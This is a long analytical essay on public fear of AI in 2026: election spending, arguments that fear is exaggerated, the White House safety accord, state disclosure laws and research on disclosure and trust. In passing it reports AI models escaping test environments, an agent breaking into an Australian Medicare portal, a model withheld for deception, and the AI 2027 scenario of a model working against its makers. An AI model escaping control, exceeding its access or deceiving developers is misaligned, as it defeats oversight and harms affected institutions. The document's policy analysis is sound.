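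Both groups mostly stayed out of the general election. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept's explanation is that the industry pulled back once it saw how the public felt. Leading the Future seems to have been cautious about discussing AI from the beginning. One of its first advertisements, for a Texas Republican, praised "American technology investment" without mentioning AI.

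**Candidates' positions.** Politicians adjusted to public opinion, mostly on data centres. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of new ones as the election approached, which Mamo took as a sign of public pressure. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

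At least one winning candidate raised the risk of extinction in a victory speech. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat, said that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own AI could wipe out humanity. He framed the danger as a complaint about the rich, which may be the easiest way to fit it into an ordinary campaign. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, also won seats in the House, and Rutinel had made that work central to his campaign.

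Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. That fear can influence politicians even without proof that anyone has lost a seat over AI. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so 41 senators who think their voters care more about other issues can block one.

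## The argument that public fear is itself the problem

Some politicians responded to worry about AI by changing their positions, and others told people to stop worrying. On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon's resignation, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. Vice President JD Vance said the same day that he didn't think Americans should be scared of anything, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*.

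Beyond the accusation that the fear is a "hoax," there are serious arguments that it does more harm than good, some of them much older than this administration. They rest on the history of technology, the interests of AI companies, the psychology of emotion, and competition with China. A reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

### Earlier panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 2006 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to make many schools and libraries block social networks, because parents feared that sexual predators were finding children on MySpace. Later research found that the danger was much smaller than the news coverage had suggested.

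Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, calls such episodes technopanics. His 2013 paper *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* is mainly about the internet, but the argument carries over to AI:

1. People have greeted many new technologies with predictions of ruin.
2. The predictions usually proved exaggerated, because people adapted.
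3. AI is another new technology, and the present fear is much like the earlier ones.
4. The fear of AI is therefore probably exaggerated too, and laws passed in a panic would cost people the benefits for little in return.

The libertarian magazine Reason applied this argument to AI in its 2023 article *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I*. In it, the economist Robin Hanson explains that nobody is very afraid of a new toaster, but people become much more scared when a technology threatens to change society, as with genetic engineering or nuclear energy. Jim Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that people can easily picture a machine taking over an existing job but not the new jobs that might follow. That is a good reason to discount some of the fear of unemployment, but it is irrelevant to whether engineers could shut down a system that resisted them.

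The record of past fears is less reassuring than it seems, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can later look like panic. PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026), a column on a conservative site, recalls that people wanted to ban steamboats from the Mississippi. Nearly 4,000 people died on the river system between 1810 and 1840, mostly in boiler explosions and fires. Congress passed a safety law in 1852 that helped reduce accidents, though the worst explosion, which killed about 1,800 freed Union soldiers, came in 1865. Steamboats did not ruin the country, but the people who feared them were right that the boilers were dangerous, and public alarm helped produce the safety rules.

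Even a perfect record of false alarms would leave some risk. Suppose people had feared that each of 100 earlier technologies would end humanity, and none did. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next one will end humanity at (0 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 1 percent. With 10,000 technologies, the estimate would be about 0.01 percent, so it depends almost entirely on which inventions count as comparable. The record is also biased, because people can only compile it if humanity has survived.

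Thierer's side can reply that every generation considers its own technology the exception. That is true, and it is a reason to distrust a general mood of doom. But I. J. Good gave a specific reason for treating this case differently: a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task could also design its successors, which earlier technologies could not do. That claim needs a direct answer, whatever happened with radio. The people raising the alarm are also different this time. They include the chief executives of three leading AI companies, who signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, while radio manufacturers gave no such warning about their products.

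### Who gains from alarm

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark had just published an essay about his fears about AI. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, summarizes the charge as a claim that talk of AI safety is a commercial tactic.

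The argument is that strict, complicated rules protect large companies from competition because small ones often can't afford to comply. It holds that frightened voters demand such rules, so large AI companies profit from frightening people and the public should treat their warnings as advertising. Others in the administration have taken up the idea. Vance compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to build a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

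Regulation often does benefit established firms, but the people who ask for it need not be lying. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly welcomed them because they sold more illegal drink when the shops were shut. A company can employ people with either motive, and one executive can have both. Albergotti concluded that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it". The safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, also accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried, but calls the company hypocritical because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem while it builds the technology.

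The last step of this argument is the weak one. Someone who profits from a warning may exaggerate it, so the warning alone is poor evidence, but that doesn't make it false. Many academics with no AI company to protect have given the same warning. Dismissing claims because the speaker profits from them would also rule out much of what the other side says. Jensen Huang, who has called the risks of AI overblown, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down.

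Trump himself raised an objection to Sacks's charge, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Companies would have little financial reason to ask for rules that would bankrupt them. Whether Sacks or Trump is right depends on the rule. Expensive paperwork hurts newcomers most, while a limit on training the most powerful models hurts the companies that are training them.

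AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* makes this more specific form of the charge about the White House accord of 29 September. In the accord, six companies promised safety checks that, according to the newsletter, they already carry out. It argues that if Congress turned the promises into law, those companies would have written their own rules, and smaller developers would have to pay to build the same systems from scratch.

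Capture is therefore a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rules, but it doesn't justify being less afraid. Evan Greer, director of the campaign group Fight for the Future, says in TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* that nobody can trust the industry's billionaires to regulate themselves, but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. Greer wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and avoid entrenching the largest firms.

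### Dread and probability

In 2001, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical student would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threat was losing $20, the typical answers were $1 and $18. Probability affected the students' answers much less when they imagined pain than when money was at stake.

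In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on findings like these to argue about how government should respond to public fear. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people attend to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is, so they demand protection out of proportion to the danger. A government that simply obeys them will spend heavily on vivid but unlikely threats and too little on common, less dramatic ones. Sunstein's first remedy was information, but he noted that discussing a tiny risk at length can increase people's fear, so changing the subject may work better. He also counted fear as a real harm that can justify some measures even when the danger is small.

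As many Americans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about human survival as said they were very concerned about AI in general, which may be because human extinction is such a vivid outcome.

People can neglect the probability of a disaster only if there is a sound estimate of it. Statisticians can count deaths from flying or estimate those from arsenic in drinking water, but for an AI catastrophe they have only researchers' guesses, which vary widely. Someone who calculates the risk without emotion may still be alarmed, because a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War.

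In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein argued that when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst outcome is terrible enough, it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. The rule doesn't help when both options have the same worst outcome. Extinction may be the worst outcome of building superintelligence, and also of not building it, if a pandemic arrives that only a superintelligence could have stopped. Choosing between the two requires at least a rough idea of which path is more likely to end in extinction.

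**Slovic's two dimensions.** The psychologist Paul Slovic spent years studying why the public and experts disagree about danger. In the research he summarised in *Perception of Risk* (1987), people rated 81 hazards on 18 qualities, such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether science understands the effects. Most of the differences between hazards came down to two dimensions:

- *Dread* is high for hazards that people consider uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and potentially catastrophic, and for those whose risks and benefits fall on different people.
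- *Unfamiliarity* is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects.

The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed expected yearly deaths much more closely than the public's did. When asked to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th.

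Slovic found that lay people's estimates of yearly deaths roughly matched the official figures, but that they used the word "risk" to mean more than deaths. He therefore did not conclude that the public was simply wrong. Suppose a motorcyclist and a family living below a badly built dam face the same chance of dying this year. Most people find the family's situation worse because the family did not consent to the danger and cannot control it, and a death count leaves out both considerations.

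In a 2002 review of Slovic's work, Sunstein replied that ordinary people often disagree with experts because they have the facts wrong, not because they have a richer idea of risk. Both explanations are surely true of some people. A survey could help to separate them by giving respondents the facts and asking again. For example, an engineers' report that a dam is safe would reassure someone who feared only that it was about to burst, but not someone who objected because nobody had consulted her about it.

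Superintelligence scores high on nearly every quality in Slovic's two dimensions. People would therefore probably dread it even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, so the strength of their fear is very weak evidence about that chance. This supports Sunstein's argument. But the whole dispute is about whether people can control superintelligence. One might say that feeling helpless distorts people's view of nuclear power, which engineers in fact have under control, but AI developers say openly that they don't yet know how to guarantee control of systems more capable than people.

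Consent is also a real problem, since the Future of Life Institute found that very few Americans want fast development with minimal safeguards. Reassuring statistics would not address an objection to having no say. But even when people's values are reasonable, a government still needs some estimate of the danger to decide how much to spend on protecting them.

Slovic also explained why a small accident can cause enormous alarm. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it changed the whole industry because people took it as a sign that the operators did not understand their own reactors. A train crash that kills dozens of people has much less effect because everyone already knows what can go wrong with trains. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also killed nobody. Although the horror in Engagious's focus groups was absurd if judged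 by deaths, it was a reasonable response to evidence about whether OpenAI could contain its models.

### *Nature* and "fearmongering narratives"

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, relying partly on the distraction hypothesis, concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks. It also questioned motives, arguing that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Sacks later accused Anthropic of spreading fear to *strengthen* the case for regulation. Fear might have either effect in different circumstances, but the disagreement suggests that both sides were guessing.

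The philosopher Huw Price replied the following year in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024), which relies on the basic safety rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had argued for hours that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials said they were appalled by the recommendation to wait, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management claimed to aim for a failure rate of one in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards estimated the rate at about one in 100.

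Price suggests using commercial aviation's accident rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. He assumes 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, is a million times higher, and even a 1 percent chance is 100,000 times higher.

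Price argues that the burden of proof is unequal, because wrongly ignoring a real danger would do far more harm than wrongly investigating an imaginary one. Doctors examine everyone with chest pain for the same reason, though they know that most of these patients are not having a heart attack. Price doesn't claim that the pessimists are right, but he argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger with enough certainty, so dismissing it was "little short of reckless".

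An obvious objection is that such a rule would forbid almost anything. If a stranger threatened to destroy the universe unless you gave him your wallet, the stakes would seem to oblige you to hand it over, however unlikely he was to carry out the threat. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that it arises for tiny probabilities, but answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny and come from leading scientists in the field.

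This is a good answer to *Nature*, because the editorial was about what people should discuss, and discussion has few downsides. The argument gives much weaker support to responses with serious downsides. A hospital examines everyone with chest pain, but it doesn't operate on all of them. A long halt in AI development could delay medical treatments and leave people poorer, so an unnecessary halt would also do harm. Price adds that people can study present and future risks together, which removes much of the reason for the quarrel. He is not a neutral observer, since he helped to found a research centre at Cambridge devoted to existential risk, but his reasoning does not depend on any particular estimate of the danger.

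### The race with China

The Trump administration argues that public fear of AI could hand China the advantage, a concern that would matter even if the danger were real. In its view, the country that leads in AI will gain decisive economic and military power, China will not slow down, and frightened voters will push the United States into slowing down alone. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that the country would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate, and added, "We don't need everybody to panic right now," according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*.

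Trump usually argues both that public fear is the problem and that the danger is a hoax, but the first claim doesn't depend on the second. He has also come closer to admitting a risk than his slogans suggest. In CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* he concedes that "we have to be a little bit careful", but not to the point of stopping an industry. Huang supported the president in less careful terms. PJ Media quotes him as saying that predictions of doom are "inconsistent with ultimately America winning the AI race", which may well be true but doesn't show that the predictions are false.

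If the main danger is loss of control, the first country to build superintelligence may also be the first to lose control of it. Sam Altman wrote in September that no amount of competitive pressure on America should justify recklessness. The administration could answer that a catastrophe that started in China would be no better for Americans, so if America alone slowed down, it would give up its lead and still face the danger.

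A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that racing gives the United States an 80 percent chance of staying ahead and the world a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and that slowing down lowers these to 60 and 5 percent. Slowing down then adds 20 points to the chance of falling behind China and takes 5 points off the chance of catastrophe, so racing is the better choice only if falling behind would be more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. That comparison will probably seem absurd to someone who has human extinction in mind, but perhaps not to someone who thinks of the catastrophe as a very expensive cyberattack. Someone who believes that slowing down would not reduce the danger, because China would carry on regardless, should prefer to race.

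Trump's claim that the United States is ahead "by a lot" also weakens his argument, because a country with a long lead can slow down and still stay ahead. "We're leading," he told reporters. "Why would I want to do anything?" China's intentions are less settled than the argument assumes. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Xi said during the visit that AI's development must always stay under human control. Such statements are easy to make, and Sacks is probably right that a binding agreement would take years. But a government that refuses to seek an agreement can't treat the lack of one as inevitable.

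### Planning for an angry public

Forecasters, campaigners and officials often try to predict or direct public fear, and pay less attention to whether it is justified. Some members of the LEAP panel thought a smaller disaster might frighten governments into preventing a larger one. Trippenbach and colleagues looked for the worries that would make people demand safety tests. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had to be able to make confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety".

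The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of the company's research. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington late in 2026, mostly because of jobs. In October 2027 someone leaks a memo showing that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers. The leak causes a furious backlash, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House still believes it must beat China, so it puts government officials on a joint committee to oversee the company and tells the public that everything is now under control.

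The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee lets the work continue, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows the work down and people keep control. The public is equally angry in both, and its anger leads to the committee's creation but has little influence on the committee's decision, which a few people make with information voters don't have.

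*AI 2027* is evidence of what five people expected, not of how the public behaves, but they got a good deal right. As they predicted, alarm grew in 2026 after news about models that had escaped their developers' control, and the White House responded with a form of oversight while insisting on the race with China. The news came a year earlier than in the scenario and mostly from the companies themselves. Political pressure has so far been weaker than the scenario predicted, since few voters rank AI among their top issues.

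### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, took part. The leaders of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD came to the meeting but did not sign, as the Hindustan Times reports. The text is one page long and describes four layers of control:

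1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
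4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord is voluntary. It has no penalties and assigns no government agency to check compliance, as The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law one day.

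The accord was openly meant to reassure the public. NPR described the meeting as an effort to address Americans' fears about AI. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the signatories promised to develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public" and said that the four layers would give the public confidence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the accord should make people more confident in what each laboratory is building. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*"

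There is nothing wrong with wanting trust. A hospital that improves its hygiene also wants patients to know. The accord also has some advantages. It took a few weeks, whereas a law or treaty might take years, and it commits rival companies to the shared principle that managers should not be the only people who check their own controls. Sacks called this far better than waiting for an international agreement.

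But the companies say they were already doing much of what they have now pledged. President Biden obtained similar pledges from many of the same firms in July 2023, as Sanger (2026) notes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the earlier pledges, said his colleagues knew at the time that pledges would not be enough. The escapes of summer 2026 happened at companies that already had safety teams and monitoring. Getting more companies to promise the same safeguards may help at the less careful ones, but it leaves unexplained why those safeguards failed before. Sanger sees one advance on 2023, a commitment to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm. The passages that Republic World quotes commit the companies only to independent assessments, which an auditor could carry out on an occasional visit.

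The administration has since added some dates. It met the companies on 3 December, and they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for each board committee to meet by the same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is also due to report on AI's risks within 120 days of its creation in October. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked whether it would bring real protection or was a public relations exercise, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

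### Telling reassurance from safety

Gottheimer's question also applies to the accord. A measure can reassure people about the danger, reduce the danger itself, or do both.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* offers a practical test from an official who negotiated agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security threats. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers. According to the official, government lawyers would strike out that wording because nobody can prove that a company has broken it.

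| Test | What would meet it for AI | What the accord and the December dates provide |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Controls that stop models escaping when testers try hard to make them | Each company sets its own minimum standards |
| Verifiable | An outsider with enough access to confirm the company's claims | Each company hires its own auditor, with no common testing method |
| Monitorable | Regular checks after the first one, as models change | An internal team and a board committee, but no outside body |
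| Enforceable | A penalty, or someone with the power to halt a release | Nothing beyond existing law |

Under existing law, a voluntary promise could acquire some legal force once a company advertises it. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that told customers it had these controls but didn't run them might face such a charge.

Bill Wright, an executive at the data storage company Everpure, says in MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that auditors need to know what data went into a model, how the model changed over time and what it did in use. Everpure sells storage for such records, but the point is right, because an auditor who sees only a company's summary cannot check whether it is accurate. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets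 the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

Another test of a measure is whether it would be worth taking if the public never heard of it. Just before the accord, OpenAI stopped work on a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it showed high levels of deception. That decision would have kept a deceptive model out of use even if OpenAI had never announced it. Renaming AI would achieve nothing if the public didn't know about it. Hiring an auditor falls in between, because the announcement may calm people immediately, but the danger changes only if the auditor finds a problem and the company fixes it. The engineers responsible for finding problems with *Challenger* found the one that mattered, but NASA had no rule that their objection would stop the launch, and the accord has no such rule either.

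A poll can't settle the matter. Quinnipiac finished its September interviews two days before the signing, so its 73 percent would be a good baseline for measuring how much the accord reassured people. But a fall to 60 percent would not make the models any easier to control. It could even do harm if fear helps keep the companies and Congress working on the problem, as it did with steamboats.

Evidence about the danger has to come from the AI systems themselves. Suppose a model escapes a closed test environment in 12 of 1,000 runs. The company then improves its controls, and an equally capable model escapes in 3 of 1,000 runs under the same monitoring. That kind of escape has become rarer, whether or not anyone feels safer. The number of incidents companies report is a worse measure, because a company that starts looking more carefully will find more of them.

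## Whether openness calms fear or deepens it

Outsiders know about the escapes of summer 2026 mainly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported them. Many supporters of openness expect such disclosures to earn the public's trust, but steady reports of disobedient machines could just as plausibly frighten people. Either could happen, depending on what a company or government discloses, to whom and how soon.

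### Who sees what

Transparency can mean disclosure to the public, to a regulator or to an auditor. Members of the public can change their votes or stop using a product, but they can rarely check a technical claim. A regulator can order changes if the law gives it that power. An auditor with access to a company's systems can check its claims, but may report only to the company. Under the White House accord, for example, auditors report to a committee of the company's board.

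The information also varies. A safety plan sets out what a company intends to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and includes a procedure for serious incidents. Test results show how a model behaved when examined, and incident reports describe unexpected problems.

Companies also have unreleased models, which matter a great deal for loss of control. The agent that broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026 was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. A company can publish an excellent safety plan without disclosing anything else.

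### What three states make companies disclose

Under California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, different people receive different information. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's passage, describes the arrangements.

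| Information | Who receives it under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Safety plan | The public |
| Report on each new model, including assessments of catastrophic risk | The public |
| Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models | The same office, as a confidential summary |
| Employees' warnings about catastrophic danger | State or federal authorities, or certain people within the company |
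| Independent audit | Nobody, because the law doesn't require one |

The public can see developers' plans and test results, but incident reports, which developers have 15 days to file, are exempt from California's public records law. Under the reporting law, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that copied a government's statistics without hurting anyone might fit neither category, so OpenAI's public incident reports in 2026 went well beyond what California requires.

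New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 resembles the New York and California laws but adds an annual independent audit from 2028, making Illinois the first state to require one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of California's bill also required audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

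The sponsors in California mostly appealed to the danger and the need for evidence, not to how frightened people were. The bill's supporters used the motto "trust but verify" and pointed out that the companies themselves had warned of serious risks. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, wanted to show that safety "does not stifle success". The governor's office promised that the law would build public trust, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes presented the RAISE Act as a check on technology companies that put profit ahead of safety, which appeals more to distrust than to fear.

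Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53 partly because the bill dealt with "highly abstract risks, such as the evasion of human control". Its complaint that the definitions were vague was fair, but its complaint about abstraction looks much weaker after a summer in which several companies' models got out of their test environments.

### Jack Clark's case for appropriate fear

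In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech that treats public fear as a reason for disclosure (Clark, 2025). Clark recalls being afraid of dark shapes in his bedroom as a child. When he turned on the light, they turned out to be a pile of clothes or a lampshade. He argues that with AI, the light shows a real creature, and that people can deal with it only if they see it. He does not promise that disclosure will calm anyone.

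The argument has four steps:

1. *Fear is reasonable.* Companies "grow" systems that they don't fully understand, and these systems have begun to write parts of the code for their successors. Clark's oldest example is a 2016 experiment in which an AI system playing a boat-racing game never finished the race. It had found that it could collect more points by driving in circles and setting the boat on fire.
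2. *Companies should tell the public what worries them, and then listen.* Clark describes a relative, a schoolteacher, who had a nightmare about being stuck behind a robot car that would not move. He expects many people to have such dreams and thinks they deserve a say.
3. *People should turn each anxiety into a demand for data.* Those worried about jobs should force companies to share economic data, and those worried about children should force them to monitor harm and share what they find. "Are you anxious about misaligned AI systems? Force us to publish details on this."
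4. *The rules on disclosure should exist before a crisis.* A crisis lets politicians take much more drastic action than usual, and they will need reliable information when it comes.

The boat is good evidence that a system can pursue a badly chosen goal in absurd ways, but it provides little evidence about whether people could stop a more capable one. The incidents of 2026 supported the step from badly chosen goals to loss of control better than anything in the speech did. Much of the speech's persuasive force comes from Clark's word "creature", although he says that his argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious. David Sacks responded to the speech at the time by accusing Clark of spreading fear to win favourable rules, but Albergotti did not believe the charge.

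It is hard to object to a company telling people about a danger and listening to them, but listening commits the company to very little. In polls, most Americans have said they want AI development to slow down. A company that listens to them and continues at the same speed has only learned more about public opinion.

The demand for data is most useful for worries like employment. AI companies know which tasks their customers hand over to AI, and economists could use that information to check predictions about jobs. But nobody can publish test results for a superintelligent system that doesn't exist yet, and reports on present models give only indirect evidence about one. Some people also object more to having no say than to being uninformed, and publishing data would not address that objection.

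The last step is the most convincing. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, and the company reported the breach by writing to an inbox for tips from the public. With a reporting rule in place, OpenAI would have known whom to tell and by when. Requiring all companies to report would also remove a reason to stay silent, since a company that publishes its failures voluntarily may lose customers to one that hides them.

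### Disclosure in place of limits

A serious objection to Clark's programme is that politicians may pass a disclosure law to avoid passing a stricter one. California offers some evidence for this. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, also by Wiener, which would have required a way to shut models down, reasonable safeguards and outside audits, and would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom vetoed it. The following year he signed SB 53, which requires companies to describe how they handle catastrophic risk but sets no standard for doing it well. New York's bill originally contained a prohibition like SB 1047's, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

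Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found that the law matched them only partially or vaguely. A company could, in theory, publish a report that its new model is dangerous and then release the model.

But Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 when SB 53 passed, so the realistic alternative in 2025 was probably no law. His stated reason for the veto was that rules should be based on an empirical analysis of AI systems, and disclosure can supply the evidence for one. Illinois has since added audits, which suggests that a disclosure law can be a first step. The objection will be much stronger if several years of alarming reports lead to no further limits.

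### How a disclosure could change fear

There are three main ways in which a disclosure might affect how afraid people are.

Openness could calm fear by reducing uncertainty. Slovic found that unfamiliar hazards seem riskier. If not knowing is a large part of the fear, even moderately bad information should calm people, especially those who knew least.

Fear may depend only on what is disclosed. If so, an incident report should raise fear and a good test result should lower it, whoever publishes them.

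When a company discloses an AI failure, people may judge whether they can trust the company as much as they judge the facts. A prompt admission suggests that it will also be honest about the next failure, but people who learn of one late may wonder what else the company is hiding. If so, the same incident should cause less fear if the company reports it in two days than if a journalist uncovers it after three months.

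If people take in information sensibly, the first two effects partly cancel out. Suppose a man thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company has poor controls over its models, and the company then publishes a test that settles the matter. If he has judged the odds correctly, 30 out of 100 such tests will turn out badly and raise his estimate to 100 percent, while the other 70 will lower it to zero. His average estimate afterwards is still 30 percent (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0).

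The effect of honest disclosure on public fear should therefore depend on what people had expected. A total of 19 incidents might relieve someone who had imagined hundreds and shock someone who had imagined none. But people don't revise their beliefs so neatly, and the calculation leaves out trust.

### Evidence from vaccines, reactors and restaurants

There is very little experimental research on AI disclosure and fear. One of the closest studies is *Safety Nudges* (2026), in which people used a tool that warned them about risks while they talked to chatbots. The researchers asked participants how concerned they were about problems such as false information, manipulation and privacy, and whether they now trusted the answers less or were merely more cautious. That distinction is useful because a person can become more careful without becoming afraid. But the study covers everyday chatbot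 use, not a company's admission that it lost control of a model.

The evidence from medicine is better. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read descriptions of a Covid-19 vaccine. Some descriptions were vague and reassuring, while others were open about the vaccine's good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

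Kathleen Mazor and colleagues (2004) found something similar when they asked 958 members of an American health plan to imagine that a doctor had made a mistake in treating them. People who read that the doctor had fully disclosed the error and apologised reported more trust and were less likely to want a new doctor, although a real mistake is harder to forgive than an imagined one.

Admitting uncertainty also seems to reduce trust less than officials fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Some participants saw only a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, while others also learned how uncertain it was. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning reduced it more.

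Research on nuclear power is less encouraging for the companies. In a study published in 1993, Slovic asked 103 students to rate how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad events lowered trust much more than good events raised it. The only event that raised trust substantially was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. The board would have had both information and power, a combination that neither SB 53 nor the White House accord gives to outsiders.

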